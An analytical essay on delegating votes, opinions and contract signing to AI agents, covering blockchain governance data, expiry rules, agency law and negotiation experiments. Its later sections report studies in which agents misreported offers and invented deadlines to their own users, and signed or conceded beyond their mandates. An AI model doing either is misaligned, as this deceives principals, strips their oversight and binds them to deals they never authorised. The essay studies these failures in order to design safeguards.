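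A better test would compare people who have a reason to leave with people who don't. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 principals have a delegate who stops voting. If 30% of those 1,000 switch delegates within three months, compared with 2% of the other 9,000, people are watching, and most of those who stay are probably satisfied. If 2% switch in both groups, the delegate's silence made no difference to whether people switched. Researchers could run the same comparison for people whose delegate voted against a view they had put on record.

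Careless people may be more likely to choose delegates who later fall silent, so the researchers should also compare how often the same people switched before and after the silence began. To separate inattention from a lack of alternatives, they could notify a random half of the people whose delegates fell silent, and give half of the notified group a short list of active delegates with similar views. If the notice alone makes people switch, they hadn't been paying attention, but if they switch only when given the list, they had lacked an alternative or the time to look for one.

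The Cardano data would be enough for half of this test. The blockchain records when each representative last voted and when each holder switched, but not what holders think, so measuring disagreement would take a survey. Talmon and Elem list the effect of inertia as a question they want to study, but they have not published the comparison.

In March 2026, only 551 of Cardano's 1,544 registered representatives were active, and they acted for 76,738 delegators, about a third of the number who had delegated by August 2025. Many of the other delegators may still be assigned to inactive representatives, which would suggest inattention. But the two delegator counts come from different sources, and some holders may have sold their tokens or chosen Cardano's option to abstain automatically.

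A delegate who doesn't vote isn't always a sign of neglect either. Fritsch and colleagues found that Uniswap's second-largest delegate in 2022 had received almost 12.8 million tokens from a single address and had never voted. The owner of that address may also control the delegate's account and not want to vote. A fair test should leave out such cases.

On Habermolt, at least some users seem to have been inattentive. Users wrote 15 critiques of their agents' opinions, and about half of these followed a special email that asked them to review particular high-risk actions. Because the researchers chose those actions for review, the replies don't show how often an ordinary opinion is wrong. The researchers could estimate that by asking a random sample of users "Is this what you think?" about a randomly chosen opinion from their agent.

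### Whether the threat of revocation is enough

A right to revoke can work even if people hardly use it. If delegates behave well because they fear losing votes, their followers have no reason to revoke. Kling and colleagues believe this fear helped restrain the Pirate Party's super-voters, although shared opinions could also explain their behaviour. Behrens and colleagues expect members to watch their delegates over a long series of votes and adjust their delegations.

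The threat of losing followers deters a delegate only if the delegate has enough to lose. Suppose a delegate with 1,000 followers values each at €10 and expects 5.7% of them to leave after a bad vote. The loss is €570, so a bribe of €600 would make the bad vote worthwhile. If half the followers would leave, the bribe would have to exceed €5,000. Cardano's representatives receive no direct pay, so they lose only influence and reputation when followers leave. Talmon and Elem concede that easy switching disciplines representatives only if holders monitor them, which holders may not do if it takes much effort.

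Revocation is also a weak threat when the present decision matters more to the delegate than all later ones. A delegate who plans to retire can ignore it, and so can one who supports a single large payment from a common fund. Once the bridge has closed for good, Chloe may not mind if Dan gives his transport vote to someone else.

With an AI agent, the threat of withdrawal has to matter to the company or campaign behind it. A company that earns money from subscriptions has a reason to fix a fault that drives away thousands of users, but much less reason to fix a misunderstanding that affects only Ada. A campaign that gives away an agent for one referendum may not care whether anybody keeps using it afterwards.

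### When a change takes effect

Even if Ada notices a bad vote at once, she may be too late to change it. Cardano divides time into five-day periods called epochs. A change of representative takes effect in the next epoch, and the count at the end of each epoch uses the voting power recorded at that epoch's start. By default, a proposal can stay open for six epochs, or 30 days.

Suppose Ada changes representative on day 23. The new delegation counts from day 25, and her voting power then supports whatever her new representative has decided, even if they voted weeks earlier. If she waits until day 26, the last epoch has already begun, and her voting power stays with her old representative. She can't be sure which epoch will be the last, because a proposal that reaches its threshold early also passes early. But representatives can change their votes while a proposal is open, so she could still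 ask her old one to reconsider.

Many DAOs give holders less time. Compound's voting contract, which Uniswap and others adapted, fixes each delegate's voting power when voting opens, and delegates can't change a vote they have cast, so a holder who sees her delegate vote badly can revoke the delegation only for later proposals. The Internet Computer, another blockchain network, fixes voting power even earlier, when somebody submits a proposal, according to Internet Computer's *Neurons*.

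These rules stop people from voting with their tokens and then selling them to someone who votes with them again. A public scheme with one vote per citizen doesn't have this problem, because citizens can't sell their place on the electoral roll. Such a scheme could let Ada change delegates until the vote closes, as long as the final count includes her only once.

Late changes are risky because a campaign could spread a false story about a popular delegate an hour before the deadline and move thousands of votes to its own agent. A scheme could stop transfers to other delegates a day before the vote closes but let people vote directly until the end. Ada could still override her delegate, and the campaign would have to persuade people to cast their own votes.

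### Correcting what an agent has already done

Habermolt's open-ended debates have no such deadline, but an agent may take part in dozens of them before its user notices a mistake.

Suppose Ada's agent has wrongly recorded that she enjoys long drives, and has relied on this in 12 debates. She notices the mistake in one opinion and corrects both that opinion and the agent's memory. The agent will use the new memory in later debates, but the other 11 opinions still stand in her name until she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues call such contributions "stranded" and point out that a more active agent leaves more of them to correct.

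The platform also can't distinguish "my agent was wrong" from "I have changed my mind". Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which they mean. The answer matters because it shows whether the opinion represented Ada when the agent wrote it. If she had voted in person last year and then changed her mind, nobody would reopen the vote. If the platform recorded every correction as a change of mind, the agent's record would show no errors, however many it had made.

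In some of the 15 critiques, users found the agent's claims too strong. One user changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception. Others wanted the agent to mention a second position or use simpler language. Habermolt's rule against hedging may well cause the exaggeration. If so, correcting one user's memory won't fix it, and the designers should change the prompt.

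In three of the 12 exchanges in which users critiqued an agent, the user gave up without saving anything. One of these users objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government. A count of saved revisions leaves out these abandoned corrections, so a platform should report them too. It should also always let users replace the agent's text with their own.

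### Four ways to end an unattended delegation

Expiry is meant for principals who never check, object or revoke. Existing rules differ in whose inactivity they measure.

LiquidFeedback's operators can set a period after which the software deactivates members who show no activity and stops counting the delegations they made. Kling and colleagues treated Pirate Party members as inactive after 180 days without a login. Members can log in without looking at their delegations, so someone who visits only to read the news can keep an old delegation in force for years.

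The Internet Computer requires more of its token holders, who lock their tokens in accounts called neurons. A neuron can vote directly or automatically follow other neurons. At least once every six months, the holder must vote, choose whom to follow or confirm her existing choices. Otherwise the neuron's voting power falls steadily to zero over the seventh month, and the network then deletes its following settings. But one direct vote on any subject renews all the holder's delegations, including those she hasn't thought about since she set them up.

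On Cardano, a representative who casts no vote for 20 epochs, or about 100 days, becomes inactive, and the tokens delegated to them no longer count. Until then, each vote they miss counts as a vote against the proposal. Suppose a proposal needs 67% support, and representatives with 60 votes are in favour, others with 25 are against, and one with 15 has stopped voting. While the silent representative is still active, support is 60% and the proposal fails. Once those 15 votes no longer count, support is 60 out of 85, or 71%, and the proposal passes. So for up to 100 days, a holder's votes may count against proposals that she supports.

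In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, corporation law ends a shareholder's proxy three years after its date unless the proxy provides for a longer period. This applies whether or not the shareholder has been paying attention or the proxy holder has been voting.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiquidFeedback | Principal's last activity | Set by the operator | Delegations stop counting |
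| Internet Computer | Holder's last vote, choice or confirmation | 6 months, then a one-month decline | Voting power reaches zero and following ends |
| Cardano | Representative's last vote | About 100 days | Delegated tokens stop counting |
| Delaware | Date of the proxy | 3 years, unless it says otherwise | Proxy ends |

Cardano's rule would almost never apply to an AI delegate, because it never has to miss a vote. Delaware's three-year limit works for any delegate, but that is a long time for software that its provider may replace several times a year. None of the four rules requires anyone to check whether the delegate still represents the principal's views.

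### What happened when delegations expired

The Internet Computer introduced its rule in January 2025. In *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, a discussion on the network's forum, a critic who writes as Accumulating.icp calculated that total voting power had fallen 22% by late March, from about 497 million to 389 million. DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, held about as many votes as before, so its share rose.

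DFINITY's influence through followers rose in some cases and fell in others. In *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*, a member compared the share of the vote that DFINITY and its followers cast on three technical subjects. The table combines these figures with the critic's. The technical figures are from slightly earlier, when about 66 million votes had lapsed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
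| DFINITY's own share of voting power | 20.0% | 25.5% |
| With followers, on general policy motions | 34.1% | 42% |
| With followers, on managing applications | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| With followers, on managing node computers | 86% | 81.7% |
| With followers, on installing system software | 94.5% | 97.1% |

The member attributes the fall on the subject of managing applications to holders of 30 million votes who had stopped following DFINITY and begun to vote for themselves. That is a large revocation, but the figures don't show whether the request to confirm prompted it. Expiry can weaken a popular delegate by removing passive followers, but it can also strengthen a large holder because everyone else's unused votes are removed. Organisers need to check for both effects on each subject.

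Some people came back after an earlier reset. When the network deleted everyone's delegations on governance questions, participation was about 40% shortly afterwards and later rose to roughly 60%. A forum member who defended the new rule took this as evidence of many "sleeper" neurons, whose owners had set up a delegation once and never returned.

Holders on the Internet Computer also had a financial reason to respond, because neurons without voting power earn no voting rewards. More than a fifth of voting power lapsed anyway. A public scheme that pays nothing would probably lose a larger share of its delegations. It should avoid giving everybody the same deadline. The Internet Computer started the renewal period for all existing neurons at once, so the balance of power shifted within weeks. If renewal dates were spread across different months, any shift would be gradual, and the organisers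 would have time to notice a problem.

### Lost votes and stale mandates

The critic would have ended the delegations of inactive holders but kept their tokens in the total. Removing those tokens lowered the votes needed for a majority from about 248.5 million to 194.5 million, which makes an attack cheaper. A supporter of expiry replied that deaths and lost passwords add to the dead votes every year, so the total can't include them forever. In a later reply in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, a defender of the rule added that inactive holders regain their voting power as soon as they act. Reducing voting power is gentler than deleting delegations because a holder can restore it with a single confirmation, without choosing delegates again.

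For citizens, the main question is whether an old delegation still helps them. Suppose a delegate votes as the principal would now wish with probability f. On a yes-or-no question, the delegation then adds an average of 2f − 1 votes to the principal's side. That is 0.8 votes if f is 90%, and 0.22 if f is 61%, the rate at which Pirate Party members had agreed with their delegates before choosing them. An expired delegation adds nothing, so by this measure expiry harms the principal whenever f is above 50%.

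This is a good argument against short time limits, but it covers only the principal's interests. If 1,000 people forget about a delegate who matches them 61% of the time, their views gain a net average of only 220 votes, while everyone who votes in person has to compete with the full 1,000 that the delegate casts. The argument for keeping old delegations is also weaker if many of the principals have died or moved away.

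Expiry may also affect people who are ill, busy or rarely online more than others, because they are likely to miss a renewal deadline. They may be the people delegation was supposed to help. Before making expiry binding, a scheme's organisers should run a trial in which expired delegations still count, and check whose would have lapsed.

Expired votes can also cause a scheme to miss its quorum, the minimum number of votes that a decision needs. Frisson, in *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, proposes tying the quorum to the number of delegated votes:

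quorum = min(maximum, max(α × delegated votes, minimum))

Suppose α is 0.5, the minimum quorum is 150 votes and the maximum is 450. If delegated votes fall from 600 to 400, the quorum falls from 300 to 200. If delegated votes fall to 200, the quorum stops at 150. Without this minimum, a handful of people could decide for everybody once most delegations had expired.

Scroll, another DAO, chose to lower its quorum temporarily so that important proposals wouldn't fail for lack of votes. Its *Emergency Quorum Adjustment* argues that security was never at risk because the share of votes needed for approval stayed the same. That is too confident, since a lower quorum lets a small group pass a proposal with fewer votes when others are absent.

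In *Periodic Followee Confirmation Follow-Up*, a member of the Internet Computer's forum objects to any fixed time limit, arguing that voters should decide how long to trust somebody, including indefinitely. Supporters of a limit reply there that delegates should have to keep their followers satisfied to keep their votes. A reasonable compromise is to let people choose any period up to a maximum. The network's designers considered three months of inactivity but, in *Periodic confirmation*, suggested six as more user-friendly. For AI delegates, a year may be enough if the provider doesn't change the model. If the provider does change it, the principal should renew sooner, because the agent she tested is no longer the one that votes.

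### A procedure for AI delegates

The platform should show Ada the agent's intended vote early enough for her to override it. If she does, the platform should ask whether the agent misunderstood her, she changed her mind, or this case is an exception. Otherwise the agent might conclude from one vote against a bus lane that she no longer cares about clean air.

Before taking an irreversible action, the agent should notify the principal and wait. Someone who reads messages once a week has only a 43% chance of seeing a notice within three days, so the waiting period should depend on how often the principal normally checks her messages. If she doesn't reply, the agent should abstain from the irreversible decision unless she has specifically authorised it. The agent can still cast an ordinary vote that the association could revisit next month. Signed agreements need stricter limits because they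 also bind other people.

A correction should also apply to the agent's earlier acts. After Ada deletes the note about long drives, the platform could rerun the agent's past decisions with the corrected memory and list those that change. It should rerun each decision several times, since a language model's answer can vary by chance. Ada could then approve the changes for all open debates at once, without searching for them.

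When a vote has closed but is not yet final, the platform should count the agents' errors. Suppose a proposal passed by 40 votes, and 30 agents voted yes although their principals had told them to vote no. Correcting those 30 votes changes the margin by 60, so the proposal fails by 20. People who dislike a result have a motive to claim that their agent was wrong, so the organisers should count only errors that the recorded instructions confirm. If a principal has changed their mind, the change should apply to open debates and future votes but not to closed votes.

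Ada must also be able to take her agent's memory elsewhere. If switching meant repeating an hour-long interview, she would have a good reason to keep a mediocre agent. Habermolt already accepts agents that users host themselves and treats them the same as its own, so a platform needn't tie people to one provider. The exported file should include Ada's original answers as well as the agent's notes, because the notes may contain the misunderstandings that made her leave. She could give the file to a new agent, test that agent on questions it hasn't seen, and switch only if it does better. The old provider should then delete its copy.

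Renewing a delegation should require some thought. The Internet Computer's web app has a button that confirms a holder's delegations for all her neurons at once. Pressing it shows that she is still active, but not that she has considered any of the delegations. To renew an AI delegate, Ada could instead answer three realistic questions on subjects in its mandate before seeing how the agent would vote.

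Three answers can't measure fidelity accurately. An agent that matches Ada 90% of the time would still get at least one of three questions wrong in 27% of renewals. A mismatch should therefore only pause the agent on that subject until Ada corrects it. The platform should keep the answers from each renewal, so that after four yearly renewals she has 12 comparisons and a better idea of whether the agent is drifting away from her views. If she doesn't respond at all, the agent should stop voting but keep its memory, so that she can restart it by answering the three questions.

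## Limiting what an agent may negotiate or sign

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns votes and opinions. If Ada's agent votes mistakenly, the mistake changes the result only if the count is close, and she can often override the vote before voting ends. An agreement, however, binds her to somebody else. Suppose her agent accepts a two-year lease at a rent 6% higher than before. The landlord then turns away another applicant and orders new windows. A week later, Ada realizes she can't afford the increase. She can dismiss the agent, but the landlord has relied on the lease and may hold her to it.

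Voting records still show how seldom people check or replace a delegate. Deciding what an agent may sign requires contract law and experiments on negotiation, because those records don't cover the consequences of a careless signature.

### Actual and apparent authority

With a human agent, agency law determines whether the signature binds Ada. Actual authority covers what she has allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority, as Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) defines it, exists when her words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has her permission. Either kind can bind her. If Ada privately tells her agent never to accept more than 5%, but has let it sign her last three leases without complaint, the landlord has a good argument that the lease at 6% is valid.

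Apparent authority can also outlast a revocation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, it ends only when the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has permission. If Ada dismisses her agent on Monday and nobody tells the landlord, a lease the agent signs on Tuesday may still bind her.

Ada therefore has to notify everyone the agent has dealt with. An AI agent may be talking to fifty companies at once, and she may not know their names, so the platform should keep the list and send the notices. Better still, it could run a register where the other side checks, just before signing, whether the agent's mandate is still in force. A landlord who knew about the register and didn't check it would find it hard to claim he reasonably believed the agent still had authority.

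The register should show what kinds of agreement the agent may sign and whether Ada has to confirm them. It should not show the highest rent she would pay, because the landlord would then ask for that amount.

### How current law treats agreements made by AI agents

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. New York instead has its own law on electronic records, described in Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes it as well settled that software agents can form contracts for their users under the act. Ada would therefore be unlikely to get out of the lease just because no human had read it.

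The law on mistakes is less settled. Stanford Law School warns in a later part of the same series that an agent may overstep its authority by filling gaps in its instructions. The act lets people reverse some mistaken transactions if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. But its drafters, writing in 1999, were thinking of someone who mistypes an order on a company's website. It is uncertain whether the rule would help a tenant whose own agent accepted a bad price.

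An AI agent can't compensate anybody either. As The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* points out, it is not a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on somebody else. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*. Baker McKenzie reads a Californian statute as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. These examples mostly concern companies, but a citizen who sends out an agent shouldn't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

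Agency law is hard to apply to AI because it normally requires the agent to consent to the relationship, as *AI agent agency* notes. Gilbert + Tobin suggest that courts could apply it anyway, and Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues for adapting its tools instead of abandoning them. Without waiting for the courts, a public scheme could require an agent's supplier to compensate the principal when the agent breaks a recorded limit.

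### What gives an agent influence in a group

How an agent bargains before signing anything affects what its principal gets. Anthis and colleagues, whose study of 746 Americans measured satisfaction with AI representatives, also ran a much larger experiment with imaginary people. They started 6,000 deliberations and analysed 5,947, because models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. In each, five agents represented five people and discussed how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Another model drafted the group's budget and revised it after each round.

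The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose Ada wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences are 10, 0, 0 and 10, half their sum is 10, and the similarity is 90.

Anthis and colleagues randomly varied six factors, and five of them affected how much influence an agent had. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state the person's preferred numbers, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 had more than the other four, and Mistral Large had less. The effect sizes in the table come from a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 deliberations among five Gemini models, which confirmed the other results.

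| Factor | Comparison | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Cooperation | Lowest setting instead of highest | 3.1 points |
| Numbers | Stated instead of left out | 2.5 points |
| Speaking order | Fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Model | Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |
| Style of argument | Logic instead of personal stories | No clear effect |

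These gains are best compared with the effect of having an agent in the discussion at all, which added only about six points. People's budgets were typically 75% similar to those of groups they had an agent in, and 69% similar to those of groups they had no agent in. If the first four effects simply add up, an agent with all four advantages would bring the budget nearly 11 points closer to its principal's than an agent with none.

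Exaggeration didn't pay. Inflated numbers gave agents less influence than honest ones in the main experiment, and about the same in the repetition.

One model drafted all the budgets, so some of these effects may come from how that model processes a discussion. It may give the last message too much weight, for example. A group could avoid this by averaging the budgets that people submit. Message length and speaking order would then make no difference, but people couldn't persuade each other, and they could move the average toward what they want by exaggerating.

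### Preventing an arms race

If Ada learns that long, stubborn messages work, she will ask her agent to write them, and the other four people will soon do the same. Most of her advantage then disappears, and the discussion becomes twenty times as long and much less cooperative. Anyone who doesn't know this tactic, or who prefers a polite agent, loses influence. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

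Competition between principals can be useful when it leads them to tell their agents more, as in Chen and colleagues' model, but competing to write longer messages may not add any information.

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent an equal speaking budget, such as ten turns to use at any time, but they haven't tested it. Agents could get around a limit on turns by writing longer messages, so the budget should also limit words. Since later speakers have more influence, every agent would have a reason to save its last turn for the end. The platform could prevent this by collecting all the closing statements at once and showing them to the drafting model in random order. It could also ask every agent for its principal's numbers, so that nobody gains by being the only one to state them.

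These rules would leave two of the five advantages in place, the willingness to be uncooperative and the better model.

### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured in dollars how much an agent's model matters. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for a few minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy. Their agents then traded with one another without consulting them again. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5.

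Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

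People who told their agents to bargain hard got no measurable benefit, although such instructions helped in the budget experiment. An agent that bargains too hard in a market can lose the buyer to somebody else, whereas the budget discussions always ended with a budget. A modest effect would also be hard to detect with only 69 people. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with books, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. In 61% of cases, an agent could tell after a five-minute chat which of two books its principal would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented.

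*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models, now superseded, bargain over real products from phones to houses. It compared deals between two strong agents with deals in which one side had a weaker agent. Sellers with the weaker agent took in 7% to 14% less, and buyers with the weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more. These figures come from only 39 cases and compare average payments of about $1.4 million, so they must mostly reflect the houses and are a poor guide to how much somebody would lose on a phone.

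In the same experiment, some agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget most often, in almost 12% of cases. Most of the stronger models did so in 1% to 3%. Some agents paid more than the list price after telling the seller how much they could spend.

Since people don't notice when a weaker agent costs them money, a public scheme should publish each model's results in standard test negotiations and offer everyone a good model for free. Sharing a model is less of a problem for separate leases than for votes, although a landlord who finds a trick that works on one tenant's agent could use it on every agent that runs the same model.

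### Do agents keep to their limits?

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents whose mandates had three bands. In one scenario, Ethan has a hospital bill for $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about any higher amount up to $3,600, and must never agree to more. Liu ran 1,435 such scenarios with each of 17 models whose weights anyone can download, but did not test the leading commercial models.

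The best model reached the right outcome without breaking a duty in 75% of scenarios, and the worst in 6%. Agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of cases. In some scenarios, the principal tightened the limit halfway through, and 13% of the agreements made after that met the old limit but not the new one. Revoking part of a mandate during a negotiation is therefore risky if the agent has to remember the change. A separate program should check the current mandate at the moment of signing.

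Liu tried such a program on one model. It cut unauthorised acts from 12% to 2% of cases, and deals beyond the principal's absolute limit from 4% to zero. Adding a checklist of the agent's duties to its instructions reduced unauthorised acts only to 8%.

The program couldn't stop agents from giving away secrets, because it didn't inspect their messages. Agents revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. To measure the effect, Liu used a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the possible gain. When it added one sentence stating its limit, it captured nothing. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploited that sentence, and today's AI opponents often fail to. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that a larger model, GPT-5.5, also disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation.

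An agent can't reveal what it doesn't know. For a first round of enquiries, Ada needn't tell it her limit at all.

### How ratification can strengthen a negotiator

Governments negotiate treaties that a parliament may then have to ratify. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that this requirement can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that a worse deal would never pass at home.

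Suppose Ada's building has a tenants' association, and an AI agent negotiates next year's rent for it. The landlord will accept any rise of 3% or more. With full authority, the agent would accept up to 8% to avoid a dispute. The tenants would ratify at most 5%, so requiring their approval shrinks the range of possible deals from 3–8% to 3–5%.

If the two sides settle in the middle of the range, the rent increase drops from 5.5% to 4%, and each tenant saves €180 a year on a rent of €1,000 a month. If the landlord always gets the top of the range, the increase drops from 8% to 5%, and each tenant saves €360 a year.

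Ratification can also go wrong. If the tenants will accept no more than 2%, there is no deal, even if most of them would rather pay 3% than look for another flat. The landlord may also have partners who must approve the deal, and if they insist on at least 5.5%, no figure in the range is acceptable to them.

The advantage depends on the landlord believing that the tenants might refuse. If he thinks their vote is a formality, he may hold out for 7%, and the tenants then reject the deal after weeks of talks. They should tell him at the start that they will vote, but the agent needn't mention 5%, because the landlord might then refuse anything less.

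The tenants must also vote on the deal themselves. If the agent that negotiated a 7% rise also casts their votes, the deal will pass, and the landlord doesn't have to worry about a rejection. Separate agents running on the same model might be nearly as likely to approve it.

### What happens when agents must ask for approval

No experiment has tested Putnam's argument directly with AI agents. The closest is in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, where Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In half of the negotiations, neither side had a user present. In the other half, one agent could consult a simulated user and needed that user's consent to the final deal.

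Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user took part only in a first conversation, the gain was 7%. When the user never said anything useful, the gain disappeared. The last result fits Putnam's argument, because somebody who approves everything doesn't narrow the range of deals. But it doesn't confirm the argument, because active users also guided their agents, and that guidance may explain the whole gain.

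Agents with a user also misled or unfairly pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without one. In 14.3% of games, they did something similar to their own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour didn't improve the results, and it occurred even with users who sent only neutral messages.

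The users in this experiment saw only their agent's messages, not the negotiation. Ada would be in the same position if her agent wrote the request for approval. The platform should therefore take the price, the length of the lease and the real deadline directly from the draft agreement and show them to her before the agent's comments.

### Can a revocable agent make a credible promise?

Ratification gives Ada's side more power to refuse, but the other side needs to know that a deal will hold. Suppose the landlord offers to insulate the flat now if Ada accepts a 5% rise and stays for two years. If she could cancel at any time, he would be foolish to pay for the insulation first.

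This is a good argument against revocable agreements, but agents can still be revocable. Ada can dismiss her agent at any time, which ends its power to sign new leases. The lease it signed with her approval still binds her, which is what the landlord needs. She should therefore be free to change her mind until she signs, and have very little freedom to do so afterwards.

The landlord may still worry that the tenants will reject 5% just to send the agent back for 4%. If he expects this, he will hold something back for a second round. The US Congress has dealt with a similar problem in trade agreements by agreeing in advance to vote yes or no by a deadline, without amendments. A tenants' association could promise the same.

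Promises about votes are harder to make credible. Suppose Eva's agent offers to support a cycle lane next month if Ada's agent opposes the bridge closure today. Ada's agent has to vote first, and Eva can override her agent when the cycle lane comes up. A scheme could let the association vote on both questions as a package, so that neither side has to trust the other. It shouldn't make vote promises binding, because Eva would lose her right to decide.

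### A graded scheme

An agent's mandate can become stricter as the consequences grow.

| Grade | What the agent may do | Speed | Ada's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Ask questions, compare offers and draft terms, without binding her | Minutes, at any hour | A short interview at the start |
| Commit within limits | Sign small agreements that she can cancel cheaply | Seconds | Setting the limits, then reading a monthly list |
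| Ask first | Sign large or irreversible agreements after she approves the exact terms | Days, if she is slow to answer | Ten minutes or more for each |

Exploring takes little of Ada's time, provided that she doesn't have to read all the output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The risks at this stage are leaked secrets and accidental promises. Every first message should therefore say that nothing binds Ada until the platform confirms it, which also makes it harder for anyone to claim that the agent had apparent authority.

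For the second grade, the limits should cover the monthly total and the length of any commitment, as well as the amount of each deal. With only a €50 limit per deal, an agent could still spend €5,000 in a hundred purchases, or take out a €10 monthly subscription that costs €1,200 over ten years. A separate program should enforce the limits, as in Liu's test.

The third grade takes the most time. Suppose the agent finds 30 possible deals a year, five of them large. If Ada spends ten minutes on each, approving all 30 takes five hours and approving only the large ones takes 50 minutes. If she reads her messages once a week, each request waits three and a half days on average, and some sellers won't hold an offer that long. The agent shouldn't sign if she doesn't answer.

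Her control may also produce worse deals. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, they could use an AI that advised them, commented on their own proposals or traded for them. The adviser was the most popular (44% named it as their favourite) and the delegate the least (19%). Yet only groups with access to the delegate did significantly better overall, because people tended to change or ignore the good proposals that the AI offered as advice. However, the game gave each player exact values for the chips, so what each player wanted was clear. An agent looking for a flat is much more likely to be wrong about what its principal wants, and her changes may then correct its mistakes.

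Ada can recover some of the lost speed by approving a range in advance, such as any two-year lease on this flat with a rent rise of up to 5%. The agent can then close any deal in that range at once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a similar approach in Claude Code, where the user approves a whole plan. For medium-sized deals, Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a period in which the principal can veto what the agent has done. The other side has to wait until the period ends, and may charge for that. A veto also protects only people who read their messages, so it is unsuitable for anything irreversible.

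Ada might start with low limits and raise them as the agent builds a good record, but success on small purchases justifies only a modest increase. Even if she would have approved all of its first 20 deals, the true approval rate could be as low as 84% by Wilson's interval, which would mean about one bad deal in six. She could accept that risk for train tickets, but not for a lease.
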